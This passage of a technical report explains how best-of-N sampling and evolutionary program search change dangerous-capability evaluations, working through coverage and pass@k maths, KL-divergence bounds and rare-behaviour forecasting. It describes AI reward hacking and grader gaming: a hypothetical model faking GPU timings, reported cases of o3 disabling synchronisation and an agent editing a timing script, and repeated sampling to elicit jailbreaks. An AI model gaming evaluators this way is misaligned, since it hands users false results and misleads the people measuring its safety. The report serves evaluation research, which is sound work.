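# Model or Search? Evaluating Dangerous Capabilities When Best-of-N Sampling and Evolutionary Pipelines Find Exploits

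## Models, samples, search processes and evaluators

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests to help decide what safeguards a model needs. In the simplest form, a tester gives the model a task a few times and records how often it succeeds. But people also run models inside programs that generate thousands of attempts at one task, score each attempt automatically and keep the best. A model's measured capability can differ greatly between these two methods.

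Suppose a company asks a model to make a program run faster. An automatic timer measures each version, but it tracks only the main queue of work on the graphics chip and misses any work that a program moves to a side queue. In about one attempt in a thousand, the model writes a version that moves the work. The program is no faster, but the recorded time drops to almost nothing. An engineer who asks for a single version will probably never see this trick. Then the company builds a pipeline that draws ten thousand versions, times them all and returns the fastest. Ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include a few that use the trick, and the pipeline will almost always return one of them because no legitimate program can match a time near zero.

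The numbers are invented, but the flaw has occurred in practice. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model being trained to write faster code for graphics chips began to produce code that ran on extra queues, while the benchmark timed only the main one. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reports a similar case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked for a fast program, OpenAI's model o3 wrote one that switched off the synchronisation step the timer relied on. An agent in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), told to speed up matrix multiplication, edited the timing script, and most of the reported speedup came from that edit. Such tricks are common enough that *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for graphics-chip code, sorts them into families and builds defences into its test environment.

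In the example, the model games the timer in 0.1% of attempts, but a pipeline built on it returns a gamed result nearly every time. A safety report that gave only one of these facts would mislead its readers. Readers given only the first would not know to expect gamed results from the company's pipeline, and those given only the second might think the model cheats whenever someone asks it for code. This matters little when the goal is a fast program. It would matter more if the check were there to catch unsafe behaviour, or if the task were to attack a computer network.

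### From one token to one attempt

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose numbers, called weights, stay fixed once training ends. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass runs the text so far through the function and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Writing a short piece of code takes hundreds of forward passes. An agent (a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a command line) can use hundreds of thousands in one run.

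The contrast that matters in practice is between a single attempt and a search over many attempts. A literal contrast between a model's forward pass and a search is of little use, because a forward pass yields one token and no working program fits into one token.

Attempts differ because the program that picks each token usually uses random sampling, which means it picks at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. One unusual pick near the start can change the rest of the output, so the same request can produce an ordinary program 999 times and a strange one the next. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, but some variation remains. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,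 a group of government evaluation bodies, points out that outputs still vary for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests. A model therefore has a range of possible outputs for a given request, some common and some very rare.

A sample, or attempt, is one complete output or one complete agent run, and it can include steps that resemble a small search. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reasoning models generate and compare several answers in their written reasoning before they give a final one. An agent may write a program, time it and rewrite it a dozen times before submitting anything. Each of these still counts as one attempt. The boundary is somewhat conventional, but in this report search begins when something outside the attempt scores the finished result and decides whether to keep it.

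### Scaffolds, search processes and evaluators

People always use a model together with other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this combination a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that includes a chat interface, web access and content processing. A scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory used to run a model. It lets the model take many steps in one attempt, read the results of its own commands and keep notes.

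A search process is the larger system that generates, scores, selects and reuses candidates around a model. It includes the budget, which is the number of attempts the operator allows. The company's pipeline uses the simplest kind of search, best-of-N, which draws N samples independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Evolutionary program search gives the best candidates back to the model as material for the next round. The budget is part of the definition because it changes how the whole process behaves. With ten attempts instead of ten thousand, the same pipeline and model would hardly ever return the timing trick.

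The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models rather than systems, but in one of its recitals signatories recognise that risk assessment should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A tester who follows that recital cannot evaluate only single attempts if users will foreseeably run large searches.

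The evaluator is the code, test or judge model whose scores determine which candidates survive. In the example, it is the timer together with whatever checks that the program still gives correct answers. The people and institutes that assess models are often called evaluators too, so this report calls them "testers". An evaluator's score is always a proxy. The company wants a fast program, and the evaluator gives it a number that usually goes down when the program gets faster. An error in that number spoils one measurement in an ordinary test, but a search also uses the number to select candidates, so an error that favours some rare candidate will put that candidate at the top of the list.

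### What counts as an exploit

An exploit here means a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator or the environment and not by doing the intended task. In computer security, the word means code that takes advantage of a weakness in someone's software. The difference matters when the task is to break into a practice server. A security engineer would call code that breaks in by the intended route an exploit, but the tester would count it as a success. Under the definition used here, code that tricks the scoring program into recording a break-in is an exploit.

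The definition is close to one from Hamin and Edelman in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. They say a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how its designers built it, and so undermines the measurement. They distinguish grader gaming, where the solution takes advantage of the automatic scoring, as the timing trick does, from solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, for instance by finding it online.

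Cheating in this sense does not require the model to have meant to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center, says explicitly that a measurement's validity depends on whether the tester's intent was violated, whatever the model intended. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise uses the label without necessarily implying deceptive intent. This is convenient when a search is involved. Among ten thousand programs, some may have moved work to a side queue because the model had reasoned about the timer, and others because side queues are a normal technique that happened to evade the timer, but the pipeline ranks them all by recorded time.

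Intent does matter for other questions. METR interprets its cases as signs that models are misaligned with their users' goals, partly because the models could say, when asked, that users would not want the behaviour. That is a claim about what a model is disposed to do, and a high score and a broken timer are not enough evidence to support it.

### Testing what a model can do

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how dangerous-capability evaluations fit into decisions at Google DeepMind. The developer works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, builds proxy tasks for the abilities this would require, and tests whether its own staff can get the model to score highly on them. It sets a score on these tasks as the threshold for danger. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can make an inability safety case, which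 argues that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to put protections in place.

One genuine success on a task shows that the model can do it in that set-up, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or more attempts might have worked. Shah and colleagues grant that it would be naive to conclude that outsiders cannot cause harm just because the developer's own staff failed to, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

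This is why testers put so much work into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, search or further training to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the usual methods. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, put it in an agent scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another. The list also includes generating many candidate responses and choosing the best, so best-of-N is itself a standard elicitation method. How much elicitation to do depends partly on which malicious actors the tester is worried about, because they differ in skill and in how much computing power they can buy.

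The main concern is that a weak test can underestimate what a model can do. A developer that relies on such a test may release the model and learn of further capabilities only after someone else tries harder to elicit them. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

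Trying harder to elicit a capability can also produce a score that is too high. The International Network warns that testers can overfit by adjusting prompts and settings to the particular test items until the score no longer reflects a general ability. It recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another. This helps when a prompt happens to suit certain questions, but it would not help with the timer, which has the same flaw on every item. A tester who adds search to avoid underestimating the model is therefore also searching for flaws in the evaluator, and has to inspect the winning candidates to learn whether the search found a capability or a flaw.

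### Testing what a model tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when someone tries to make it succeed, while propensity is how often it does something when nobody asks for it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases or an appetite for risk, and argue that these need their own kind of measurement. More capability only helps with a task, but too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. For example, a system that is too averse to risk fails at investment choices, as does a reckless one. The researchers kept their test questions easy so that a wrong answer would reveal a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

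In a capability test, the tester may also tell the model outright to do the dangerous thing, and may push it to. Such an instruction would ruin a propensity test, which is meant to show what the model does without one.

Evasion of human oversight needs to be tested as both a capability and a propensity. The European Commission's chapter lists the capability to evade oversight as a source of risk, and separately lists the tendency to use capabilities harmfully under propensities. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, holds that people lose control of an AI system only if it has both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control. To test the capability, a tester instructs the model to get something past a check and sees whether it succeeds. To test the propensity, the tester gives the model ordinary work with the same check in place and counts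 how often it bypasses the check without being told to.

Under these definitions, the one-in-a-thousand figure from the opening example is a propensity, because the company asked only for speed. The same model could well succeed far more often if an engineer told it to fool the timer, and we can't measure that rate by counting unprompted cases. The pipeline's near-certain result is harder to classify. Nobody asked for the exploit there either, but the company set up a procedure that rewards it above everything else.

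### Where the exploit came from

The model, the search process and the evaluator all played a part in the pipeline returning its impossibly fast program. The model wrote the program, which it could do only because training had left it with some chance, however small, of producing such code. The search process drew ten thousand attempts, where an engineer would have drawn one, and kept the one with the fastest recorded time. The evaluator recorded the wrong time because its timer didn't count all the queues. The developer can retrain the model, the company can cut the number of attempts, and whoever maintains the timer can make it count all the queues. Any of these changes might be enough to remove the exploit from the pipeline's output, but only retraining changes the model.

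## How repeated sampling turns rare outputs into likely ones

Suppose a model succeeds at some task with probability p each time it tries. "Succeeds" can mean whatever a tester wants to count, including the production of an exploit. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

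coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers also call this pass@k. When k is much smaller than 1/p, coverage grows almost in proportion to k, so ten attempts are about ten times as likely to include a success as one. Coverage reaches about 63% at k = 1/p, then levels off towards 100%.

In the timing example, p is 0.001, and the pipeline returns an exploit whenever at least one of its N attempts contains the trick. This happens in 0.1% of searches with one attempt, 9.5% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000.

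The formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same prompt and that no attempt uses another's output. This holds for best-of-N but not for evolutionary program search, which puts earlier candidates into later prompts and so changes p during the run. Even for best-of-N, p is specific to the model, prompt, scaffold and temperature, and changing the prompt may change p substantially.

### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

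A tester has to estimate p. The obvious method is to make n attempts, count the c successes and put c/n into the formula in place of p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, warns that this consistently underestimates coverage. For example, if p is really 10%, ten attempts include at least one success 65% of the time, but a tester who estimates coverage this way from ten attempts will get 49% on average. This happens because the coverage curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the coverage estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

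The paper gives an estimator without this bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. The attempts are independent, so any given group fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share is therefore also (1 − p)^k, which makes the estimate right on average for any n of at least k.

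The estimator can still be very imprecise. When n equals k, there is only one group of k samples, so the estimate is either 0% or 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says that the n samples must be independent draws from the model and that n should be reasonably large relative to k. It also warns against using the number of test cases as n. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is one attempt, and counting it as nine successes out of ten makes the result meaningless.

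### Why averages over many tasks improve slowly

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, on five sets of mathematics and coding tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, where each attempt was a whole agent run, a larger model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time scored 43% with a single attempt. These models are now far behind the best ones, but how coverage grew with more attempts is still informative.

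Coverage rose smoothly as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude, but much more slowly than the formula for a single task would suggest. On one task, the failure rate (1 − p)^k decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each extra attempt. The average across tasks instead roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the shortfall in coverage by a fixed factor.

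*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the mix of tasks. If p is 50% on every task, a model will have solved all but 0.1% of them after ten attempts at each. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but about 9% of tasks will remain unsolved after ten attempts and about 1% after 100. The model solves the easy tasks almost at once, which leaves mostly tasks where p is below about 1/k. How fast the average improves depends on how many such tasks there are.

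A Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a flexible family of distributions for a quantity between 0 and 1, with density

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A smaller α puts more of the tasks close to p = 0. To get the expected failure rate after k attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate over p. The extra factor just raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

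expected failure rate = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

Writing this out with the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, gives

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(−α), so the failure rate falls as a power law with exponent α. The evenly spread set has α = β = 1, which gives a failure rate of 1/(k + 1). With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate.

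The result also holds beyond the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). When they reexamined the earlier data, the curves for Pythia, a family of small models, were exponential on each of 128 mathematics problems, as the simple formula predicts, while the averages followed power laws with exponents from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Data on repeated attempts to get harmful answers out of several models showed the same pattern, except for Llama 3 8B. That model gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard prompts and its average improved faster than any power law.

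Testers can easily misread the slow curve because it describes a collection of tasks, while a safety decision may depend on just one, such as getting past a specific check. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the curve partly reflects how people design benchmarks, deliberately including tasks of varying difficulty. On a single task, the failure rate falls exponentially as k grows, and coverage can go from negligible to near certain within two orders of magnitude of k, as it does with the timing trick between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

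Some tasks may also have p = 0, and for those no budget helps, so the average levels off below 100%. It is hard to tell these tasks from very hard ones using data. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in the models' training. But a model with a p of one in 10,000 on a problem would fail all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time, so that many failures don't rule out a p that small.

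### A success counts only if something recognises it

Coverage assumes that someone can identify a successful attempt. With a proof checker or a good set of software tests, higher coverage directly improves results. Brown and colleagues had no such checker for ordinary mathematics problems, so they tried the usual substitutes. These included a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and so can't find a rare right one, and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. When Llama-3-8B made 10,000 attempts instead of 100, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra 9,900 attempts were almost useless because the selection methods couldn't reliably identify the right answer, even though nearly every problem had one among its attempts.

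An exploit doesn't have this problem, because the flaw it uses also gives it a high score. Search can therefore be very good at finding rare exploits but poor at finding rare good work, even with the same model and budget.

Brown and colleagues found a small case of this in their own data. One of their grade-school mathematics problems had a wrong answer in the official key. Llama-3-70B never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so the evaluator counted the problem as unsolved. The smaller Llama-3-8B gave it several times, and the evaluator counted the problem as solved. They also found that 11.3% of the software bugs had tests that gave inconsistent results when run twice on the same code. With 250 attempts, a model has many chances to pass such tests by luck.

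The same arithmetic applies to false successes as to real ones. If an evaluator wrongly accepts a failed attempt with probability f, and its errors are independent, then it accepts at least one of k failed attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that wrongly accepts 1% of failures. That error rate is good for single attempts, but after 50 attempts per task the evaluator will report success on 39.5% of tasks even if the model never succeeds.

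Their experiment used a much worse evaluator. They gave Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without changing the wording. A keyword check, which accepted any answer that contained no listed refusal phrase, reported success on 100% of the requests. A stricter judge, a second model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, reported 50%. Some of the answers they inspected were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. Nobody had validated the stricter judge for this use, and the researchers' own reading of the answers, which they describe as informal, gave about 42%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but the 100% clearly came in large part from the keyword check. If a tester finds an evaluator acceptable on single answers and then uses it to pick winners from thousands, the resulting numbers will mean very little.

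### How far best-of-N can move a model's outputs

Best-of-N sampling raises the probability of any output at most N-fold, whatever evaluator it uses, even a badly broken one. Let q be the probability that one attempt produces a particular output. Best-of-N can return that output only if at least one of the N attempts produces it, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, which is Nq. The same argument works for a whole class of outputs, such as every program that games the timer.

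*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula that leads to the same bound. Let a be the probability that a single attempt scores no higher than a given output, and b the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, then a − b = q. The best of N attempts scores no higher than the output with probability a^N, and strictly lower with probability b^N, so best-of-N returns the output with probability a^N − b^N. This equals q times a sum of N terms, each at most 1, so it is at most Nq. For the top-scoring output, a = 1 and the formula becomes the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − q)^N. If Nq is also small, that output becomes nearly N times as likely.

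Testers can also use the bound in reverse, to infer a minimum single-attempt rate without measuring it. If a best-of-10,000 pipeline returns an exploit in at least 99.99% of runs, the model must produce that kind of exploit in at least about 0.09% of single attempts. However, an output with a probability of one in a billion per attempt has less than a 0.001% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples, so best-of-N sampling at this scale is very unlikely to find outputs that the model almost never writes.

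A second bound concerns the whole range of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under best-of-N and its probability in a single attempt, then average over the outputs that best-of-N returns. Since no ratio exceeds N, the divergence is at most log N. The tighter bound is

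divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

This expression comes from the case where every output is so rare that no two attempts coincide. Each output's score has a percentile u among single attempts, and these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such percentiles has density N u^(N − 1). The divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the expression above.

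Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Search can at most make the preferred output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the expression keeps growing with N. The expression is close to exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is much less than 1, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts and moderate N.

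With natural logarithms, the bound is 3.6 at N = 100 and 8.2 at N = 10,000, so making the search a hundred times larger adds less than 5. A small divergence doesn't show that a search will rarely return exploits, although people who tune models often read it as a sign that the model's behaviour has mostly stayed the same. If the timing trick is a single program with probability 0.001, a search that returns it every time has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, which is well within the bound for N = 10,000.

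### When more search makes the result worse

The timing example also shows why a larger budget may harm the user. Suppose that 10% of attempts produce a program that really is faster, 0.1% use the timing trick, and the rest change nothing. The timer ranks the trick first, the truly faster programs second, and the others last. The pipeline returns a truly faster program when at least one of the N attempts produces one and none uses the trick, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

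| Attempts (N) | Returns an exploit | Returns a truly faster program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.5% |
| 44 | 4.3% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The best budget is 44 attempts. Beyond that, the company pays for more computing and gets worse programs, but the winner's recorded time keeps improving on average, so someone who watches only the timer will see no reason to stop.

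Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used the smaller ones to choose among N answers. As N grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. In the mathematics results in *Large Language Monkeys*, the selection methods stopped improving but didn't get noticeably worse. Results fall rather than level off when the evaluator's errors at the very top of the ranking favour bad outputs. An evaluator that is merely noisy tends to waste the extra attempts, but one with a flaw that some rare output can trigger will eventually select that output.

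The benefit of extra search also levels off quickly, while the chance of returning a rare exploit keeps rising. If the winner of a best-of-N search is compared with one fresh attempt, all N + 1 attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the winner beats the fresh attempt with probability N/(N + 1), ties aside. This win rate is 99% at N = 100 and 99.99% at N = 10,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper limit in general, and conclude that fewer than 1,000 samples are enough for a very good trade-off between the win rate and the divergence. From N = 100 to N = 10,000, the chance of returning a one-in-a-thousand exploit rises from 9.5% to near certainty.

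Large searches aren't always a mistake. If p were zero for every exploit, or the evaluator had no flaws, more attempts could only help. A company can also keep searching if it can inspect the winning outputs and throw out the exploits. But the right number of attempts depends on the rate of exploits, which the company usually doesn't know in advance.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

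Measuring that rate by plain sampling takes many attempts. A tester who sees no exploit in n attempts can rule out values of p above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because at p = 3/n an exploit would have turned up 95% of the time. To show that a search with 10,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of finding an exploit, the tester has to confirm that p is below about five in a million, which takes nearly 600,000 attempts without an exploit. Meeting the same standard for a search of any size takes about 58 times as many attempts as the search itself.

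In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by extrapolation. They were concerned that a developer tests hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send billions. For each test query, they estimated the elicitation probability, the probability that a single output shows the behaviour, instead of recording whether the query produced a bad output. A query that gets a refusal nearly every time can still have a small elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, so the researchers studied how the highest value grows with the number of queries.

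The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score marks the top 1/1,000 of queries and the tenth highest marks the top 10/1,000. The researchers fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares, then extend it to a smaller share, for example 1/100,000. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel. The researchers assume that the scores belong to this type, and motivate the assumption by analogy with other regularities in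 language models.

They tested this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances on four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more serious error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

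The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries leads to the bad output. This chance is 1 minus the product of all the values of 1 − p, which is the coverage formula with a different p for each query. It could be high even when no single query had a high probability of producing the bad output.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the model's probability of writing one specific harmful answer instead of estimating it from samples. This takes little compute and can measure probabilities too small to show up in any feasible number of samples, but it misses every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller experiment with real sampling, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. In 75% of the relevant cases, the forecasts correctly predicted that some query would have an elicitation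 probability above 50%. However, a keyword is a weak evaluator, for the same reasons as in the experiment with Llama 2.

The method has limits, most of which Jones and colleagues state themselves. The line is sensitive to chance because it is fitted to ten data points, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. The method also requires test queries to come from the same distribution as later ones, and they won't if users find new kinds of query or adapt their queries to the model's answers.

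The last condition matters a great deal for search. A best-of-N pipeline sends the same query every time, so a tester needs only p for that query. The low-compute calculation could supply p if the tester already knew which exploit to look for, but nobody knew to look for the timing trick until the pipeline returned it. A search that rewrites its prompts in response to scores is an adaptive user of the kind the forecasts leave out.

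The alternative is to search for the behaviour directly during the test. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser may miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, or may find one that is too rare to come up in practice. Whether a behaviour is too rare to matter depends on the user's sampling budget. An exploit with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear when an engineer asks for a single program, but a best-of-N search with a million attempts has a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

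## What evolutionary program search adds to repeated sampling

Evolutionary program search lets later attempts build on earlier ones, which best-of-N sampling does not. The two best-known systems come from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented its successor in *AlphaEvolve*. Neither system retrains the model during a search, so only the prompts change.

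### One round of the loop

One of FunSearch's problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three of them lie on a line. The user supplies an evaluator and a skeleton program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, skipping any point that would complete a line. Only the short function that assigns the priorities evolves, and its score is the size of the set it produces. One round goes as follows:

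1. FunSearch draws two parent functions from an archive of earlier ones, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It copies both into a prompt, labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1, and adds an empty heading for version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new function and measures the resulting cap set. It rejects functions that run out of time or memory or give invalid output.
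5. FunSearch stores the function with its score, and a later round may pick it as a parent.

To favor high scores in step 1, FunSearch groups functions that have the same scores on every test input, and picks a group with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T). When T is large, all groups are about equally likely to be picked, and when T is small, FunSearch almost always picks the highest-scoring group. T falls steadily as new functions arrive, then jumps back up, so the search alternates between trying many parents and concentrating on the best.

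AlphaEvolve runs the same loop but gives the model more information. Its prompts usually show the parent programs' scores and the output from running them, and can include equations or whole research papers. The model normally replies with a list of passages to replace, which lets it edit programs of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. The evaluator can start with tests that need little compute and run the more demanding ones only on candidates that pass.

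FunSearch used around a million samples for its published results, while Novikov and colleagues report that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. Stronger models and fuller prompts probably explain much of the difference. FunSearch used a small, fast model and gained nothing from a larger one, but AlphaEvolve improved with better models. Ordinary users can also generate thousands of samples. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial service that supplies the models, the archive and the software that builds the prompts. AlphaEvolve users have to provide the evaluator themselves.

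### Keeping different programs alive

A search that always edits its best program can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small change improves even though a quite different program would score higher. FunSearch reduces this risk by dividing its archive into islands, which start from the same initial program and evolve separately. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

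AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs by features other than their score and keeps the best one of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A long program with a mediocre score can survive as the best long program, and may later prove a better starting point than the program with the highest score.

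Even with these devices, a run can fail. FunSearch found its record 512-point cap set in eight dimensions in only four of 140 runs. People who use evolutionary search therefore often start many runs and keep the best result, which is best-of-N sampling with a whole run as each sample.

### Programs that do their own searching

In most of its mathematical work, AlphaEvolve has the model write a program that searches for solutions, instead of asking it for a solution directly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports on 67 problems, describes this search mode. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The program usually starts from the best solution found so far, and its score is that of the best solution it reaches.

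One slow, compute-intensive model call can therefore start a second search that runs through millions of candidates using much less compute. A thousand model calls could lead to a billion candidates, so the number of model samples badly understates the amount of search. The inner search is also ordinary code, which will try number combinations that no language model would write out. It is well suited to finding inputs that an evaluator scores too highly, and AlphaEvolve has found flaws in its own evaluators as well as new mathematics.

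### Why saved intermediates matter

Suppose a program needs two changes, A and B, to reach a very high score. Each attempt has a 1% chance of making A and, independently, a 1% chance of making B. A single attempt therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making both, so repeated sampling takes 10,000 attempts on average.

Now suppose A alone raises the score a little, while B helps only once A is present. An evolutionary search keeps the first program that contains A and then asks the model to edit that program. Finding A takes 100 attempts on average and adding B takes another 100, for a total of about 200. This assumes the model leaves A in place while it edits.

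We can also work out the chance of success within N attempts. The stepwise search fails if no attempt makes A, which has probability 0.99^N. It also fails if some attempt makes A but neither that attempt nor any later one makes B, which has probability (N/100) × 0.99^N. Its chance of success is therefore

1 − 0.99^N × (1 + N/100)

| Attempts (N) | Best-of-N finds both changes | Stepwise search finds both changes |
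|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, so 200 attempts here give at most a 2% chance. The stepwise search reaches 60% because that bound applies to attempts from one fixed prompt, and the search changes the prompt once it finds A. The bound still holds for each prompt separately. A hundred attempts at A can raise its probability at most 100-fold, and the same is true for B, so together they allow up to a 10,000-fold increase.

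The gap widens with each added step. If a result needs m changes, each with probability p and each raising the score when it is added, direct sampling takes about 1/p^m attempts and stepwise search about m/p. For three changes with a probability of 1% each, that is a million attempts against 300. A tester who drew 600,000 single attempts, enough to clear a model for a best-of-10,000 search, would still have a 55% chance of missing this result, which an evolutionary search might find in an afternoon.

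This advantage depends on the intermediate raising the score. If A alone changes nothing that the evaluator measures, the search is no more likely to keep a program with A than any other, and most of the advantage disappears. An archive that keeps unusual programs may still save A by chance. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch for problems where the score shows how much a candidate has improved, and consider theorem proving a poor fit because a proof usually just passes or fails. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score is smooth enough for hill climbing, and sometimes performs poorly when it isn't.

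The same condition applies to exploits. A timer gives a graded score, so a partial trick that takes 5% off the recorded time is kept and becomes the starting point for a better one. With a check that reports only pass or fail, an exploit that needs three pieces scores nothing until all three are in place. The model may still make progress if the prompt includes error messages, which can carry information the score leaves out. But a tester who wants to know whether evolution could assemble an exploit should first check how the evaluator scores a partial one.

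### Whether a better model still matters

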